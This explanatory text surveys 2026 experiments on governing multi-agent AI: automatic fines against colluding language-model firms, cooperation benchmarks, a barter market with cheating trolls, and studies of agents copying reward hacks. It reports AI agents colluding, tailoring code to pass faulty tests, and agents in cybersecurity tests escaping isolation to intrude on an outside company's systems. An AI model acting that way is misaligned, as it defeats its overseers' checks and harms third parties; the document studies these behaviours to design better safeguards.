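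According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Becker's theory of deterrence predicts that agents will comply more often when the penalty is larger or more likely, and that the wording of the rule will make no difference. The paper compares this theory with two other explanations of compliance, deference to whoever issued the rule and social norms.

### Two firms and an automatic regulator

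*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines by having pairs of language models run two competing firms. In each round, both firms decide how much to make of two products, and the price of a product falls as the firms' combined output rises. In the setting that the experiment replicates, a unit costs $40 or $50 to make, and each firm can make one product for less than its rival can.

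The firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. In the replicated setting, the price is 100 minus half of total output. If both firms choose best responses in a single round, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444. If they divide the products between them, each makes 60 units of one and earns $1,800. A firm that also made 20 units of its rival's product would gain $200 in that round but risk losing $356 in every later one. Collusion can therefore be self-enforcing, and the designer has to break up an equilibrium that both firms prefer to competing.

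Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **No rules.** Each firm's instructions are to maximise its long-run profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The instructions also forbid collusion, dividing the products and restricting output, but no penalty follows.
- **Published rules with automatic fines.** One program looks for signs of collusion in the firms' output, and another issues warnings, fines and suspensions according to a published file. Fines start at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms can work their way back to good standing by diversifying.

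Six pairings of models each played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Three pairings had the same model on both sides (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three combined two different models from this group.

The main measure is a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4. It depends on how far the firms specialise, and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive benchmark. At that benchmark, a firm in the replicated setting devotes about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A share above about 84% is enough by itself to put the run in tier 4, which counts as severe.

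| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The mean tier was lower with fines than with no rules in all six pairings. With the written prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

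### What the firms were responding to

The deterrence condition predicts the drop in collusion. In the replicated setting, collusion is worth $356 per round to each firm. The lowest fine takes $630 of a colluding firm's $1,800, which is enough to deter collusion if the regulator catches the firm at least 56% of the time. The highest fine takes the full $1,800, so catching the firm 20% of the time is enough.

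However, 81 of the 90 runs with fines included at least one warning, fine or suspension, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Firms that knew the rules and chose best responses from the start would have avoided nearly all of these, but the firms in these runs lacked that knowledge. The notices that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reproduce list the kinds of conduct under review but not the thresholds, and they include the fine rate only when a firm is already paying fines. The instructions also encourage firms to explore different strategies. The firms therefore seem to have learned from penalties, much like the trial-and-error learners that Brafman and Tennenholtz studied. Some of the penalties may also have been mistakes, because the program infers collusion from patterns of output.

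It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. In every round, the notices reported each firm's status and advised firms under review to diversify. The written prohibition included no such feedback, and no regime used the notices without the fines. A firm following the latest advice in its prompt would have looked much like a firm avoiding a fine.

The outcome measure has a similar problem, because the tier tracks specialisation, which the regulator penalises. Firms could lower their tier by making some of both products without becoming much more competitive. Total profits were 16% lower with fines than with no rules, but the fines themselves may account for part of that difference.

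Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fine schedule by trying several versions in the same market. They then kept it unchanged for new runs, so the results are a fair test for this market but weak evidence about others. With only two firms, it is relatively easy to see who is colluding with whom. The models are older than those in use in December 2026. Newer models might work out sooner that collusion is unprofitable, or they might find ways to collude below the thresholds.

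Written rules worked better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested models that could send a confidential file to an outside specialist. A brief written rule reduced violations and a detailed one eliminated them. But the models gave up little by complying, because sending the file with approval was worth 9 and sending it without approval was worth 10. A program that checked each action against the file's original restrictions also prevented every violation, although the models kept attempting them. The same violation rate can therefore result from agents complying or from the environment stopping them.

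### When cooperation is one of several equilibria

*CoopEval* tests whether models cooperate when doing so is an equilibrium. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The benchmark includes this game and three other dilemmas, and adds one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round.
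- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but agents can see a partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that stays out while the other delegates then gets at most 1 instead of 2.
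- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its victim more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

The paper proves that mediation and contracts can achieve the payoffs of any outcome that every agent prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, and can do so in an equilibrium without empty threats. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if play is likely enough to continue. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a 50% chance of continuing would be enough. But all agents defecting is still an equilibrium under every arrangement, so these arrangements meet only the some-equilibrium target.

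The researchers told six models to maximise their own points and matched them in every combination. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Arrangement | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
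| None | 0.07 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.20 | Qwen3-30B, 0.40 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.09 | Qwen3-30B, 0.32 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, 0.87 | 1.00 |
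| Contracts | 0.80 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 1.14 | 1.00 |

(A model can score above 1 with contracts because other agents may pay it.)

Much of this fits the theory. Without an arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, which is the best response for an agent whose only goal is to maximize its points. When an arrangement made cooperation worthwhile, they cooperated far more often, and their most common stated reasons were their own payoff and strategic equilibrium.

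The results also show that the existence of an equilibrium is a poor guide to how often agents will play it. Cooperation is an equilibrium under all the arrangements, yet the averages range from 0.23 to 0.80. Reputation worked less well when play was more likely to continue, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

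In *CoopEval*'s stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also regularly failed to play the equilibrium that was better for everyone. The game has the same structure as the joint project, where complying is an agent's best choice only if it expects the others to comply. This result counts against assuming that agents will reach the good equilibrium just because they all prefer it.

The last column suggests another way for a population to reach best responses, even if individual models calculate badly. If users can compare models and keep switching to whichever earns most, the remaining models will behave more and more as the theory predicts. This selection also removes cooperative models where no arrangement protects them, which is why the score without an arrangement falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

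### Eighteen traders and a growing number of trolls

Ng and Shen tried a wider range of arrangements in a simulated marketplace in July 2026. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Making a unit lowered an agent's utility by 1, and receiving a unit it needed raised its utility by 3. Agents bartered with their neighbours, and either side could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to care only about their own total utility.

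The researchers ran each arrangement once, for 200 rounds. During the run they added trolls, which were simple programs that always cheated. There were 4 trolls from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151. The table shows the average utility of the original agents, added up over the rounds.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | Rounds 151–200 (16 trolls) | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
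| A mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

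Ng and Shen adapted the automatic fines from the experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Before the trolls arrived, utility was 318 with or without the fines. The fines' advantage appeared only later, and it can't have come from deterring the trolls, which always cheated whatever happened to them. A likelier cause is suspension, which kept trolls out of the market for three rounds at a time. Suspension is a form of regimentation. The mediator is too, because neither side can cheat once both have delegated a trade to it.

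The result was worst when agents could spend their own utility to punish others. Each unit spent reduced the target's utility by three. Ng and Shen attribute the result to free-riding, with each agent leaving punishment to others. But if no agent had punished another, the result should have been close to that of the run with only messages. It was 41% lower even before the first troll arrived, which suggests that agents did punish one another.

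Contracts did best in *CoopEval* but worse than messages alone here. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the run with messages only. They also breached 21% of the contracts that fell due. The penalty for a breach was 6, twice the value of a unit, so breaching a contract for a single unit would rarely have been a best response.

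The ranking is only suggestive because each arrangement had one run. Ng and Shen also replaced the simple trolls with language models told to sabotage the mediated market. The most effective instructions lowered the other agents' total by 13%, but the first set of instructions raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute the increase to the extra trade that those trolls brought, but it might be due to chance. If chance alone can produce differences of that size, the 7% advantage of automatic fines over messages alone is weak evidence that fines work better.

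### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

The theory assumes that other agents' behaviour influences an agent only by changing its payoffs. But people also imitate one another, and language models may do the same because they learn from what people write. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether language-model agents imitate reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting its flaws.

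Each agent had a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

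Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped agents from copying it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

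Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or agents may simply learn a working method from the record. Incentives may also explain the cheating. An honest program was certain to fail the faulty test, a cheating one might be accepted, and the instructions set no penalty for cheating. Cheating was therefore a best response from the start for an agent whose only goal was to have its work accepted. On this reading, the agents that complied when working alone did so because they were disposed to follow the rule, and the shared record weakened that disposition.

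Some of the evidence fits this reading. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such message, only 4 of 68 agents did. But incentives don't explain why agents copied cheats marked as rejected in the record, since those cheats had apparently gained nothing for the agents that wrote them.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures may overstate how much agents copied their neighbours. Only six agents in each network, about 3% of those free to choose, could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most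 of the initial 11% must have cheated for other reasons. Vaid found one such reason in a separate experiment, where seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly such behaviour spreads. Agents were unlikely to find the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive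 to what they read there.

### What imitation does to the guarantees

Under a self-enforcing rule set, a single violation that leaves the other agents' payoffs unchanged does not affect their incentive to comply. Agents that choose best responses will keep complying after seeing it, but agents that imitate may stop, even though complying still gives them a higher payoff.

Imitation also changes how to read the tolerance of a rule set. Suppose each violator leads m others to break the rules on average. If m is below 1, one initial violation leads to an expected total of

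1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

violators. That is 2 if m is 0.5 and 5 if m is 0.8. A rule set with a tolerance of 2 could then withstand one faulty agent on average in the first case but not in the second. If m is 1 or more, the violations can keep spreading until there is nobody left to copy them, and the designer would need a rule set that works even if almost everyone ignores it.

Enforcement by reputation relies on agents seeing who has cheated. A public record of violations deters agents that calculate whether cheating benefits them, but it may also teach imitative agents to cheat. Publishing who broke a rule without showing how would keep some of the deterrence, but it would make accusations harder to check. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and ensuring that warnings arrive before acceptance. Vaid also suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from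 the record would stop cheating from spreading.

### Telling incentives from dispositions

An agent that complies might be responding to incentives, or it might be disposed to follow rules or help others whatever it gains. The distinction matters to a designer because the first agent will stop complying if detection fails, and the second won't be moved by a larger fine. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, describe how experiments can tell the two apart when an agent helps another at its own expense. They propose four kinds of test:

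1. **Change only the incentives.** For example, tell the agent that future partners will see its decision. If it becomes more helpful, incentives play a part.
2. **Offer something with little further use.** Credits can buy things later, but being given a task one enjoys is mostly valuable in itself. An agent that gives up pleasant tasks for a partner it won't meet again is probably not expecting a return.
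3. **Change the partner without changing the incentives.** If the agent's behaviour changes, disposition plays a part. If it doesn't, the test shows nothing.
4. **Change the partner in a way that alters the incentives.** If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, incentives probably aren't the cause. If it does, either explanation is possible.

Each test rests on an assumption about what the change affects, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several. They tried this in a simulation where models earned credits to pay their running costs and could give up credits or tasks they favoured to benefit another model. A model whose balance fell below zero would be shut down.

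GPT-5.6 Sol showed mixed motives. It gave more to others when its decisions were public, which suggests that it responded to incentives. It was often willing to be shut down so that another model would gain 10,000 credits if the prompt called that model its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called it a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise identical, so the difference suggests that disposition also mattered. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as highly as its own in nearly all cases, and making its decisions public had little effect.

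These motives changed with the prompt. When told that they were in a repeated evaluation and would be scored on their average credits, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models change their behaviour easily with the framing of a task, so the results may not carry over to other settings. The models' own explanations don't reliably account for their behaviour either, because some changes left little trace in the reasoning visible to the researchers.

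A designer could apply the same approach to fines. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 10 and the chance of detection is one in five. A fine of 40 costs a violator 8 on average and a fine of 60 costs 12, so an agent that maximises its expected payoff breaks the rule at 40 and complies at 60. An agent that complies at both levels, and also when it knows nobody will check, has some other reason to comply. One that breaks the rule at both levels may not be responding to fines. Rewording the rule without changing the numbers would test whether the wording affects compliance. The market experiment's main results come from a single schedule of fines, so they can't show whether firms stopped colluding at the point where collusion became unprofitable.

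### External rules, dispositions and accountable institutions

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the market experiment, argues for relying on external rules. It points out that training can leave a model with goals that its developers neither intended nor detected, and that such a model may treat written instructions as non-binding. Even agents that behave well individually may collude. The paper therefore recommends that designers ask which environments make compliance the best response, and that they monitor agents and reward or penalize their conduct while the system runs. It presents this approach as an addition to training, not a replacement.

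A penalty deters an agent only if it threatens something the agent wants to keep. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports on a simulated society in which one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. The paper concludes that deterrence "works only through the dispositions of the agent". Anchor is a working example of the troll that Slavkovik and colleagues imagined, but one agent instructed to cause trouble isn't evidence about agents in general.

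The argument of Pierucci and colleagues is therefore stronger for regimentation than for fines. A mediator that completes both sides of a trade, or a program that blocks a forbidden file transfer, works regardless of the agent's goals, whereas a fine works only if it sets back those goals. *Guardrails Between Agents* suggests targeting the owners of agents through contracts, liability and regulation, since penalties can deter owners even when they don't deter the agents.

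Other researchers want developers to also build suitable dispositions into the agents. Huang and colleagues argue for this because rules can't distinguish some situations. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 add a practical reason, since an agent disposed to report a faulty test needs no penalty and doesn't pass the cheat on. But a rule designer in an open system can't count on every developer to supply such agents, and Perrault and Wilder's experiments show that a change in the prompt can easily shift a disposition.

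Törnberg is wary of assuming that either approach will work. Rules that succeed among people often rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas operators can copy or replace agents, and how agents respond to incentives "remains an empirical question". He proposes seven principles, which he applies to scientific research by AI agents:

- Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it, for instance by reviewing other agents' papers before submitting their own.
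- Those who enforce the rules should record their reasons, and agents should be able to appeal to somebody independent.
- Different bodies should make decisions that call for different standards, such as whether a finding is sound and whether it is important.
- Judgments should come from agents with different operators and, if possible, different underlying models, because copies of one model share its errors.
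- The system should reward agents for finding mistakes and should correct its records.
- People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents can then choose how to pursue those goals.
- Designers should compare rules experimentally and revise them when agents respond in unexpected ways.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that puts several of these principles into practice. He acknowledges that the principles can backfire. An agent that has to write reviews to earn the right to publish might write superficial ones or trade favourable reviews with other agents.

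Accountability also affects deterrence. In the earlier example, a violation gains an agent 10, and the designer fines 20% of violations and mistakenly fines 5% of compliant acts, so the fine has to be about 67 to deter violations. Appeals that overturned every mistaken fine and no others would reduce the required fine to 50. If appeals instead overturned half of all fines, deserved or not, the designer would have to double the fine to about 133.
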